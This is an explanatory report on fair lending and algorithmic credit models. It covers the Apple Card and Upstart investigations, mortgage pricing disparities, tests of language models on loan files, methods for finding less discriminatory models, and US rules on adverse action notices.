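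In November 2019, three months after the Apple Card launched, customers' complaints spread on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank that decided on applications, had unfairly refused women or given them lower credit limits than men. Goldman denied using sex in its decisions. The New York State Department of Financial Services (2021), which supervised the bank, investigated for more than a year.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) investigated claims of discrimination in Apple Card lending. Its staff reviewed Goldman Sachs's policies for signs of intentional discrimination and analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that the department found comparable outcomes for men and women with "equivalent credit characteristics" and no violation of fair-lending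 law. However, the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Banking Dive reports that Goldman and Apple dropped a rule that had made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

The department's finding is much stronger evidence than the complaints, which mostly compared a few couples. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit files, for example if one holds most of the accounts. But the department investigated a different question from the one Relman Colfax asked about Upstart. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and approves people with the same score at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.

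| Credit score | Approval rate | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 700 | 500 |
| Low | 40% | 300 | 500 |
| Approved in total | | 750 | 650 |

Comparing people with equal scores shows no difference between groups, but comparing the totals gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.87, which would have triggered a search for alternatives at Upstart. Both results are valid, because the first comparison tests whether the lender treats similar files alike, while the second shows how the whole system, including the score, affects each group.

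The Apple Card finding makes it unlikely that Goldman held women to a stricter standard, but it doesn't show that the model's inputs were equally accurate for both sexes or that no fairer model existed. The finding concerns outcomes, and the department did not identify Goldman's model as a neural network.

### Public mortgage data and the missing credit scores

Mortgages are the one large market where outsiders can study thousands of American lenders at once, because federal law requires most of them to report each application along with the applicant's race. In 2021, journalists at The Markup used reports from 2019 to compare applicants with similar finances. Planetizen (2021) quotes their estimates of how much more likely lenders were to refuse each group than similar White applicants:

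- 40% for Latino applicants
- 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants
- 70% for Native American applicants
- 80% for Black applicants

These figures are relative. If lenders refused 5% of White applicants, an 80% increase would mean refusing 9% of similar Black applicants. Lenders would then approve 91% of the Black applicants and 95% of the White applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.96. The same decisions can therefore produce an 80% higher refusal rate and a ratio that easily passes Upstart's threshold.

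Industry groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores. Lenders report scores to the government, which removes them from the public data to protect borrowers' privacy. Suppose lenders refuse 4% of applicants with high scores and 14% of those with low scores, whatever their race. If 90% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants have high scores, lenders would refuse 5% of White applicants and 9% of Black applicants. Black applicants would then be 80% more likely to be refused, entirely because of a difference in scores that was missing from the journalists' data.

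Using confidential data, the economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that minority applicants tend to have much lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means or the home's value. These and other observable risks explained most of the difference in refusal rates. The economists attribute at least part of the remaining gap of one to two percentage points to risks they couldn't observe directly.

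The industry's objection is largely right about the size of the gap between applicants who look the same to a lender, but that doesn't make the remaining disparity harmless. Bhutta and colleagues also found that automated systems run by government-backed mortgage programmes recommended minority applicants for approval less often, even though the systems don't use race. A lower credit score isn't a perfectly neutral explanation, since scores are less accurate for people with little credit history.

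These findings don't isolate the effect of a particular lender's model, because a refusal in the public data may come from a government program's software, the lender's own rules or a loan officer. Most other consumer loans have no such public records.

### Interest rates at online mortgage lenders

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace avoided part of the missing-information problem by studying prices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy many American mortgages and bear the loss if borrowers default. They charge lenders for taking on this risk according to a grid based mainly on credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders therefore pay the same for default risk on any two borrowers in the same cell of the grid, so if one borrower is charged a higher interest rate, credit risk can't be the reason.

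*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) links public and commercial data to compare borrowers with equivalent risk. It reports that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than others, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. One plausible reason is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, which an algorithm could learn to do as well as a loan officer could.

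An often-quoted 2019 draft put the difference at 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. It also suggested that gaps were about 40% smaller at fintech lenders, which take applications online. In the published version, however, fintech lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA).

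Interest rates are only part of a mortgage's price, because borrowers can pay an upfront charge, known as points, to lower them. In a separate 2021 study of FHA loans, Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in interest rates. A gap in rates alone is therefore weaker evidence of unequal pricing than it looks. The comparison between fintech and other lenders also provides little evidence about neural networks, since a lender can take applications online and still price loans with a simple table.

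### Language models given loan files

Researchers can test general-purpose language models without a lender's permission. Donald Bowen, McKay Price and colleagues (2024) took real mortgage applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked models from three leading companies whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended denying Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than White applicants with otherwise identical applications. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved as often as White applicants. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and narrowed the gap in rates.

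This design is simple, and pairing also makes it sensitive. Suppose a model approves 180 of 200 files labelled White and 172 of the same files labelled Black, with ten approved only under the first label and two only under the second. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 26. If the 180 and 172 approvals came from two separate groups of 200 people, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five, and differences in credit quality between the groups could also explain it.

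In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), Azime, Kanubala and colleagues gave ten open models small loan datasets from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They compared the results for men and women, rather than swapping the applicant's sex in otherwise identical files. The models included versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, and two models adapted for finance.

When the models received each application as a plain list of fields, with no solved examples, none matched a basic logistic regression, and most did no better than a rule that approves or refuses everyone. The two finance models had no clear advantage. Including up to eight solved examples in the prompt improved performance by 4.9% to 59.6%, but the effect on fairness varied between datasets.

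The researchers also wrote the same facts in six formats, from computer code to a sentence such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The sentence format and another closer to ordinary English tended to give better predictions but wider gaps between men and women. A scorecard doesn't have this weakness, because income affects the total the same way however a form presents it.

The fairness figures are less certain than the finding about wording. The datasets contain 614, 1,000 and 1,451 applications, and the researchers tested on only a fifth of each, about 290 in the largest. Men outnumber women in all three. If 60 of those 290 applicants were women and the model approved about 60% of everyone, a gap of at least ten percentage points between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in six.

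Both studies also used models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so their figures are a poor guide to what a lender would see in December 2026. The paired test itself is still useful, because a lender can rerun it whenever it changes the model or the prompt. The lender should test with its own prompt, since adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to remove the approval gap in the mortgage experiment.

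In these experiments, the researchers told the model the applicant's race or sex, which a working lender's credit model normally doesn't receive. An ordinary credit model would therefore pass a paired test even if its other inputs together revealed race. Paired tests are more relevant where a lender has a language model read whole documents, because names, addresses and employment histories can reveal race or sex. A finding of bias applies only to the model and prompt tested, so it is evidence about actual borrowers only if a lender uses both.

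### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table compares the three approaches.

| Evidence | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside access, as at Upstart, Earnest and Goldman Sachs | Linking a gap to a particular model, input or rule | Outsiders can rarely check the figures, and the lender may since have changed the model |
| Public mortgage data | Comparing many lenders over time, using the race applicants report | Credit scores are missing, and the data don't show which model or person decided |
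| Paired tests of language models | Isolating the direct effect of stating race or sex | They miss disparate impact from other inputs, and test no lender's actual decisions |

Of the three, only inside access lets an investigator test an alternative model on the lender's own applicants. It requires legal powers, as in New York and Massachusetts, or the lender's consent, as at Upstart. Lenders that expect a bad result have little reason to consent, so a handful of voluntary audits can't show how common disparities are. Relman Colfax noted in 2024 that few, if any, other public documents applied fair-lending tests to a real credit model and its data.

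None of these cases provides a clear public test of a deployed neural network. Earnest's model was a hand-weighted scorecard, Upstart's monitor described the company's model only as "AI/ML", and the mortgage studies combine lenders that use many different systems. The language models are neural networks, but researchers tested them outside any lender. A network that reads raw payments would also be harder to audit than Upstart's model, whose named inputs the monitor could examine one at a time. An auditor would have to probe embeddings and alter payment histories, which would require access to customers' highly private records.

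In 2024, Upstart, the two advocacy groups and the monitor jointly asked regulators and legislators to create public records for personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans, like those for mortgages. The records would include the race that applicants report. Outsiders could use them to decide which lenders to examine first, but not to learn how a network reached its decisions.

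## Less discriminatory alternatives

The last step of the American disparate-impact test is to determine whether a different model or policy would serve the lender about as well with a smaller disparity. Lenders that test their own models also search for such alternatives, and they need to know where to look and how much accuracy to give up.

### Why equally accurate models approve different people

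Suppose a lender has money for 100 more loans and 200 applicants who are about equally safe. Half have a steady salary but missed a payment two years ago, and half have a clean record but an irregular income. In both halves, 15% would default. One model ranks the salaried applicants slightly ahead, and another ranks those with clean records slightly ahead. Whichever model the lender uses, 15 of the 100 loans default. But if 60 of the salaried applicants and 30 of the others belong to group B, the first model approves 30 more people from group B.

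Models with nearly equal accuracy can approve different applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. It is common because training involves many arbitrary choices. A neural network starts from random weights, and its developers choose the number of layers, the inputs and the sample of past borrowers. Each choice can change which applicants fall just inside the cutoff while barely affecting AUC.

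In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) measured how much a firm could gain from this randomness alone. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions on random resamples of the same data. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between two groups, and measured its gap again on fresh data.

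On a dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, the chosen decision tree's gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average tree's. For random forests, the reduction was only about one point, but the chosen model also made slightly better decisions. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not reduce it by a statistically significant amount. Random retraining can therefore help with little or no loss in performance, but it would close only a small part of a gap like the 18-point one in the earlier example, where the lender approved 60% of group A and 42% of group B.

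*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of multiplicity, nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. It says the law should require businesses to search for one, since plaintiffs are poorly placed to do so. This is a good argument for giving businesses that duty, but the alternative may be only slightly fairer.

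### Choosing a point on the curve

A lender can plot each candidate model by accuracy and adverse impact ratio. The candidates that no other model beats on both measures form a curve, often called a frontier. In this invented example, model 1 is the lender's current model.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.799 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.83 |
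| 5 | 0.780 | 0.88 |

The lender can discard model 3, because model 2 is both more accurate and fairer. The other four lie on the curve. Moving from model 1 to model 2 raises the ratio by 0.06, with one fewer pair of borrowers ordered correctly per 1,000. Moving from model 4 to model 5 raises it by 0.05, with 13 fewer pairs ordered correctly. A lender willing to lose up to 1% of its AUC would accept any model with an AUC above 0.792 and choose model 4, while one unwilling to lose any accuracy would keep model 1.

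*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on interviews about how companies test for fairness, reports that a few companies build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% to 2% of the best. Search methods varied widely between companies, and participants complained that regulators had never specified how to test.

With thousands of candidate models, some will look fair on the test data by luck, so the lender should measure its choice again on data not used in the search. In the income experiment, the random forest that looked fairest among 100 was also the fairest on new data only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish a firm for considering and rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory, because even a firm that searches honestly will often reject such models.

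### Dropping or reshaping variables

The traditional method is to find the inputs that contribute most to a disparity and remove or modify them. A compliance team usually does this late in development, using applicants' actual or estimated race and sex.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports tests of this approach on credit card models, conducted with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. Adjusting a few inputs made the models less accurate and improved fairness little, if at all. Automated methods, which generated a range of alternative models, produced larger gains in fairness for smaller losses in accuracy. FinRegLab suggests the automated methods did better because they take more inputs into account at once.

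The published chart of these results covers AUCs from about 0.855 to 0.870 and adverse impact ratios from about 0.72 to 0.80, so both the possible loss of accuracy and the gains in fairness were small. Even a ratio of 0.80 would have triggered a further search under the 0.90 threshold that Upstart's monitor used.

When a lender drops an input, correlated inputs can take its place. To prevent this, Hurlin and colleagues, whose work Atif and Giudici summarise, also tried neutralising an input after the model was trained, for example by giving every applicant the same value for it. They found that this can improve fairness in some cases with only a limited loss of accuracy.

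Relman Colfax automated the traditional approach when it tested Upstart's model. It searched many combinations of inputs for those that reduced disparities, and also adjusted the settings that control training.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each past borrower counts in training. The usual weight for a borrower in group *g* with outcome *y* is

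w(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y)

which is the share of such borrowers one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Suppose the training data has 1,000 borrowers from each group, and 20% of group A and 30% of group B defaulted.

| Past borrowers | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, defaulted | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| A, repaid | 800 | 0.94 | 750 |
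| B, defaulted | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| B, repaid | 700 | 1.07 | 750 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a default rate of 25%, so inputs that only reveal who belongs to B are less useful to the model. Developers can use the method with trees, scorecards or neural networks. They need to know each past borrower's group, but the finished model can score applicants without this information.

### Adding a disparity penalty

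A developer can also change what the model tries to achieve. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, train credit models to minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λD

where *pᵢ* is borrower *i*'s PD and *yᵢ* is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The first part is the ordinary prediction error. *D* measures the disparity between two groups, and λ sets how much it matters. At λ = 0 the model ignores disparity, and raising λ moves it along the curve towards fairness.

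*D* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another. Suppose three members of A have PDs of 10%, 20% and 30%, and three members of B have PDs of 14%, 26% and 44%. Paired from lowest to highest, their PDs differ by 4, 6 and 14 percentage points, so the distance is the average, 8 points, or 0.08. Comparing all borrowers pushes the model towards equal approval rates, while comparing only those who repaid pushes it towards equal opportunity.

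### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the fixed measure of disparity with a second network. The first network, with weights θ, predicts default. The second, called the adversary and with weights φ, tries to guess each borrower's group from the first network's PD. In its simplest form, the objective is

min over θ, max over φ: E(θ) − λG(θ, φ)

where *E* is the credit model's prediction error and *G* is the adversary's error. The adversary adjusts φ to make *G* small, and the credit model adjusts θ to keep *E* small and *G* large. Training alternates between the two.

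With two groups of equal size, an adversary that can only guess has an error of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. An adversary that identifies the group correctly 80% of the time, and assigns each guess a probability of 80%, has an error of 0.50. Suppose λ, the weight on the adversary's error, is 0.5. A credit model with an error of 0.40 whose output allows that 80% accuracy scores 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.15. A slightly less accurate model, with an error of 0.41, whose output reveals nothing about the group scores 0.41 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.065. Training minimises this score, so it favours the second model.

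In this form, adversarial training conflicts with calibration when groups have different default rates. If the PD contains no information about group, both groups must have the same average PD. If the true default rate is 20% for group A and 30% for group B, an average PD of 25% is too high for A and too low for B. A strong penalty on differences between all borrowers' scores has the same effect. Recalibrating the model overall doesn't help, because the errors are in opposite directions. A lender that adds up PDs to decide how much money to set aside for losses may therefore want a separate, calibrated model for that purpose.

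### Cutoffs by group and disparate treatment

The simplest way to close a gap is to use a different cutoff for each group. A related method, reject-option adjustment, changes only the decisions near the cutoff, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Neither method requires retraining the model.

| Method | Protected characteristic used in development | Used when deciding on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
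| Choosing among retrained models | To compare them | No |
| Dropping or reshaping variables | To find and test the variables | No |
| Reweighting | To set the weights | No |
| Disparity penalty | In every training step | No |
| Adversarial training | In every training step | No |
| Separate cutoffs or reject-option adjustment | To set the rule | Yes |

The last column matters legally. If the cutoff is 25% for group A and 35% for group B, two applicants with identical files and a PD of 30% get different decisions because of their group. That is disparate treatment, even if the lender is trying to narrow a gap. A model trained with a penalty gives both applicants the same PD and the same decision.

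Using the characteristic at decision time doesn't always help the disadvantaged group, either. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* audited a lender that had underestimated default among Black borrowers. The audit notes that including race and gender in the model would correct such errors but would violate fair-lending law. The correction would raise Black borrowers' PDs.

Training with the characteristic is easier to defend, but lenders still worry about it. FinRegLab found that fear of a disparate treatment claim had slowed the use of penalties and adversarial training in credit. Lenders adopting machine learning had become more willing to let compliance teams use these methods, but did not let the developers who build the first version use them. The amended Regulation B may revive the worry because it forbids deliberate proxies. An opponent could argue that a model trained to narrow a racial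 gap relies on such proxies, and the lender could reply that every input predicts repayment and that the same formula applies to everyone.

Separate cutoffs also have a practical weakness. Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that separate cutoffs can satisfy a fairness criterion at one level but fail it when the lender changes them, which lenders do as their funds and appetite for risk change.

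### The cost in accuracy

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested several of these methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The impact ratio compares a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position, with other applicants. None of the models received these characteristics as inputs.

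| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| After reweighting | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 |

The neural network ordered 58 more pairs of borrowers correctly per 1,000 than logistic regression did, but it also widened the disparity. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, an approval ratio of 0.58 would mean approving about 35% of the disadvantaged group, and a ratio of 0.85 would mean approving 51%. Reweighting achieved the ratio of 0.85 but reduced the number of correctly ordered pairs by 11 per 1,000. The adversarially trained model still ranked borrowers better than logistic regression, with a much smaller disparity, so choosing logistic regression would have been a poor way for this lender to reduce the gap.

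Results vary more on other lenders' data. Medina-Olivares and colleagues tested their penalty on eight public credit datasets, comparing borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. The version they used compares the groups' scores separately among defaulters and repayers. With a small penalty (λ = 0.1), a neural network's AUC fell by at most 0.005 on six of the eight datasets and from 0.856 to 0.833 on a seventh.

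On the eighth, a set of car loans, it fell from 0.638 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing, probably because the network gave everyone nearly the same PD. That removes any disparity between the groups' scores but makes the model useless. The researchers' own hybrid of a scorecard and a neural network fell only to 0.611 on the same loans, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the data. A lender therefore has to draw the curve for its own portfolio, because a penalty that barely reduces accuracy at one lender could make the model useless at another.

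### The dispute over Upstart's alternative model

Relman Colfax's search produced an alternative to Upstart's model that reduced the approval gap for Black applicants. The monitor would recommend such a model only if it passed ordinary validation and did not create or significantly worsen a large gap for another protected group or become meaningfully less accurate for one. Upstart accepted these conditions but disagreed with the monitor about how much overall accuracy the alternative could lose.

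Upstart judges its models by a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment, where lower is better. To estimate a model's score, the company divides past loans into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. With five parts, the monitor calculated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that if Upstart repeated the test on similar loans, there was about a 68% chance that the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure. The monitor argued that Upstart accepts this uncertainty whenever it adopts a model, so it should also accept a fairer model whose average error is no more than 10 points higher.

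Upstart instead compares two models directly on the same loans. An invented example shows how the methods can disagree.

| Part of the data | Error of current model | Error of alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 |
| 2 | 110 | 114 |
| 3 | 95 | 99 |
| 4 | 120 | 124 |
| 5 | 105 | 109 |
| Average | 106 | 110 |

The current model's average has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the monitor would accept any alternative with an average of up to 110.3, including this one. Upstart would reject it, because it is 4 points worse on every part. The errors vary mainly because some parts are harder to predict, and that affects both models equally.

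Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is less accurate than another. But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter to the business, which was the monitor's main point. The monitor's range doesn't measure business importance either. It would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5 with 15 parts instead of five, even though a prediction error would have cost the same.

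Relman Colfax also tested whether a fairer model that is less accurate in development remains less accurate on later loans. It trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on older loans. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five parts of the data. Upstart normally replaces a model only for an improvement of at least one point, so a difference of 0.4 is negligible by its own practice.

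This test is suggestive but not decisive. The monitor used a single XGBoost model instead of Upstart's full system, and it chose which inputs to drop using data that included the later loans. That could have made the alternative look better than it would in practice.

According to Relman Colfax, an alternative could predict default alone almost as well as the existing model. This suggests that much of the lost accuracy was in predicting early repayment. The monitor expected an alternative to bring Upstart direct economic benefits, but the change would also affect the banks and investors that fund the loans. Upstart argued that it can't accept the loss of accuracy that some banks tolerate, because it depends on those investors and its business is to offer the most accurate predictions possible.

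Some other lenders set a fixed tolerance and may accept, for example, a fall of up to 5% in a standard accuracy measure, especially if they would tolerate the same fall in a model already in use. Such a lender would find it hard to argue that a 3% fall makes a fairer model unworkable.

The monitor warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, because developers have already optimised the existing model for accuracy, but it acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. The monitor never recommended that particular alternative because Upstart had by then replaced its model. Upstart has since developed its own search method based on adversarial training. It planned to use this method for approval gaps only when the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check Upstart's claims for the method.

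The most useful comparison would be in money and loans. A court or a lender's board can judge, for example, whether approving 500 more good borrowers is worth a $40,000 rise in expected losses, but would struggle to judge a difference of 8.9 points on a confidential error score.

### What mathematics rules out

A lender may say that its disparity is unavoidable because the groups have different default rates. Laufer and colleagues worked out when that defence holds. They measure a model's value to the lender as

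U = T − cF

where *T* is the share of good borrowers it approves, *F* is the share of future defaulters it approves, and *c* is the relative cost of approving defaulters. If decisions may include some randomness, a decision rule with equal approval rates and at least the same value exists whenever *U* is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, c n₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of good borrowers and defaulters, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each group that would repay. Group 1 has the higher share.

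In the two-group example, with 1,000 applicants in each group, 800 people in A and 700 in B would repay. The lender would gain $3 million from the 1,500 good borrowers and lose $3 million on the 500 defaulters, so *c* is 1. The threshold is 1 − 0.667 × 0.1, or 0.933. The lender's model approves 61.2% of good borrowers and 20.4% of defaulters, so its *U* is 0.408. Because this is below the threshold, the groups' different default rates don't make the model's disparity unavoidable.

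However, the theorem proves only that a fairer set of decisions exists. Finding it could require advance knowledge of who will repay, which no model provides. The result refutes the claim that equal approval rates always cost a lender money, but it doesn't show that a usable model could achieve them without that cost.

Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the best alternative is NP-hard, even for a lender with complete information about its applicants. Their proof relates it to the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to an exact total, for which no known method is fast in every case. But they also proved that such a lender can efficiently find an alternative as close to the best as it likes. If the law requires an alternative only when the improvement is meaningful, computational difficulty is a weak excuse for not finding one.

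For simpler models, an exact search can be practical. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun proposed one in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the method limits both kinds of error on a fixed dataset and uses mixed-integer programming to look for a less discriminatory linear model, such as a scorecard. Mixed-integer programming can also prove that no better solution exists within the given limits, which random retraining can't do. The proof would apply only to that dataset and to linear models, so a neural network might still do better.

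In court, a plaintiff can search for a less discriminatory alternative with hindsight. Someone who already knows which past borrowers repaid can write a rule that approves exactly those people and then approves equal shares of each group among later applicants. The rule has perfect accuracy and no disparity on the available records, but it is useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should ask how an alternative could reasonably be expected to perform in future, and should be wary of one much more complex than the lender's model. To decide whether the lender did something wrong, they would use only data it had before deploying the model.

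### When an approval harms the borrower

All these methods treat an approval as a benefit, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused. Lydia Liu and colleagues examined this problem in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their credit example, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. The expected change for someone with a PD of *p* is

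75(1 − p) − 150p = 75 − 225p

which is zero at a PD of 33%. Lending to people with a higher PD lowers their scores on average.

In the two-group example, the lender breaks even at a PD of 25%, so it expects to lose money on applicants with a PD of 30% or 50%. Loans would raise the scores of those with a PD of 30% by 7.5 points on average and lower the scores of those with a PD of 50% by 37.5 points. The table applies these figures to group B, starting with its safest members and assuming that refused applicants' scores don't change.

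| Approved out of 1,000 in B | Reason for the number | Average change in score across group B |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | Lender's 25% cutoff | +22.1 |
| 555 | Equal opportunity | +23.1 |
| 580 | Everyone with a PD of 30% or less | +23.3 |
| 600 | Equal approval rates | +22.5 |
| 1,000 | Everyone | +7.5 |

Some extra lending helps group B, but beyond 580 approvals each additional loan does more harm than good. In this example, equal approval rates still leave the group slightly better off than the lender's usual cutoff. Liu and colleagues showed that, with other distributions of risk, either equal approval rates or equal opportunity can leave a group worse off than ordinary profit-seeking would.

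Their model covers only one round of lending and measures welfare by credit score. A loan that pays for urgent car repairs may save someone's job even if they later miss payments, while a default can bring debt collectors as well as a lower score. The model also leaves out the harm of refusing applicants with little credit history, who then miss the chance to build more by repaying the loan.

The argument is much stronger against alternatives that close a gap by approving people who are very likely to default than against a model that finds more good borrowers. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, criticise fair-lending practice for concentrating on equal outcomes, and argue that it should also consider how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. A lender could raise group B's approval rate by approving some of its refused applicants at random,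 but about 44% of them would default. If bank records helped the lender identify safer applicants, it could approve the same number with fewer defaults.

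## What lenders must tell applicants and supervisors

Rejected applicants want to know why they were refused and whether they can fix the problem, while supervisors want evidence that the model works and that the lender manages it properly. The law divides these demands into four duties, and a lender can meet one while failing another. For example, a notice that gives overdrafts as the reason for a refusal doesn't show that the model's estimated probabilities of default are accurate.

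| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a rejected applicant reasons | Lender must send them or offer to | Applicant can usually get them by asking for an explanation |
| Explaining how an automated decision works | No general federal right | Right of access under data protection law |
| Offering human review | No general federal right | Right under data protection and consumer credit law |
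| Showing a supervisor that the model is sound | Bank examinations, with non-binding guidance | Banking supervision now, AI Act duties from December 2027 |

### Adverse action notices in the United States

ECOA, the federal law against credit discrimination, also requires lenders to give reasons for adverse action. Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, making an existing account's terms worse and refusing to raise a credit limit. A lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice. The notice must include either the reasons or a statement of the applicant's right to ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains.

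Regulation B requires specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they missed a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The CFPB adds in its official commentary that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the factor's connection to repayment isn't obvious. It doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

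The duty covers policy rules as well as the model. If a lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the reason it must give is the bankruptcy, even if the model gave the applicant a PD of 8%.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes a separate duty when a lender refuses an applicant based at least partly on a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant about their right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The lender usually lists at most four factors, in order of importance, but can add a fifth if recent credit inquiries were a key factor.

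A list of these key factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because the score may not be what led to the refusal. Suppose a lender's neural network uses a bureau score of 640 along with the applicant's bank records. High card balances lower the score most, but the refusal results from overdrafts. The lender must disclose the card balances under FCRA and the overdrafts under ECOA. An applicant who saw only the FCRA disclosure might pay down the cards and still not get the loan.

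### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the agency said the rules are the same whatever technology a lender uses. A lender therefore could not use a model too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods was "not a cognizable defense". The agency also warned that lenders who explain a finished model by approximating it must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

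The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the checklist of common reasons on Regulation B's sample form. A lender may not tick the closest reason if none on the list fits. For instance, if a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender considers profession a guide to future income.

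In another example from the circular, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. The CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and that the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought. A network that reads merchant names in transactions can easily refuse an applicant on similar grounds, and an accurate notice might then have to mention pawnshops or nightclubs.

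The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to NCLC (2025), the withdrawal covered 69 documents and left the underlying statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged. The agency said it did not intend to prioritise enforcing the guidance in the meantime.

Most of what the circulars required therefore still applies, because it comes from older rules. The ban on ticking the closest box is in Regulation B's appendix, and the requirement for accurate reasons has no exception for complex models. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (April 2026) likewise states that lenders' machine-learning models must comply with both ECOA and FCRA. Lenders and applicants no longer have the agency's view of how much detail is enough. A lender can now argue more easily that "purchasing history" is specific, though a court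 could still disagree.

The amendments that ended disparate-impact liability under Regulation B in July 2026 left the notice requirement in place. But notices are a poor substitute for testing. An applicant may spot a suspicious reason in a notice but can't tell from it whether the lender refuses one group more often than another.

### A vague notice and a specific one

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant for the $10,000 loan because the network gives a PD of 31%, above the 25% cutoff. The main causes are three overdrafts in the past 90 days and loan payments that are high for the applicant's income. The lender could send either of these notices:

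> **Vague:** We cannot approve your application because you did not reach the required score. Main factor: banking history.

A specific explanation might read, "We cannot approve your application. The main reasons are three overdrafts on your checking account in the past 90 days and existing loan payments that take up 46% of your monthly income."

The first sentence of the vague notice gives a reason that Regulation B expressly rejects. "Banking history" is little better, since it could mean overdrafts, a low balance or a newly opened account. The notice also omits the loan payments, although they were a principal reason.

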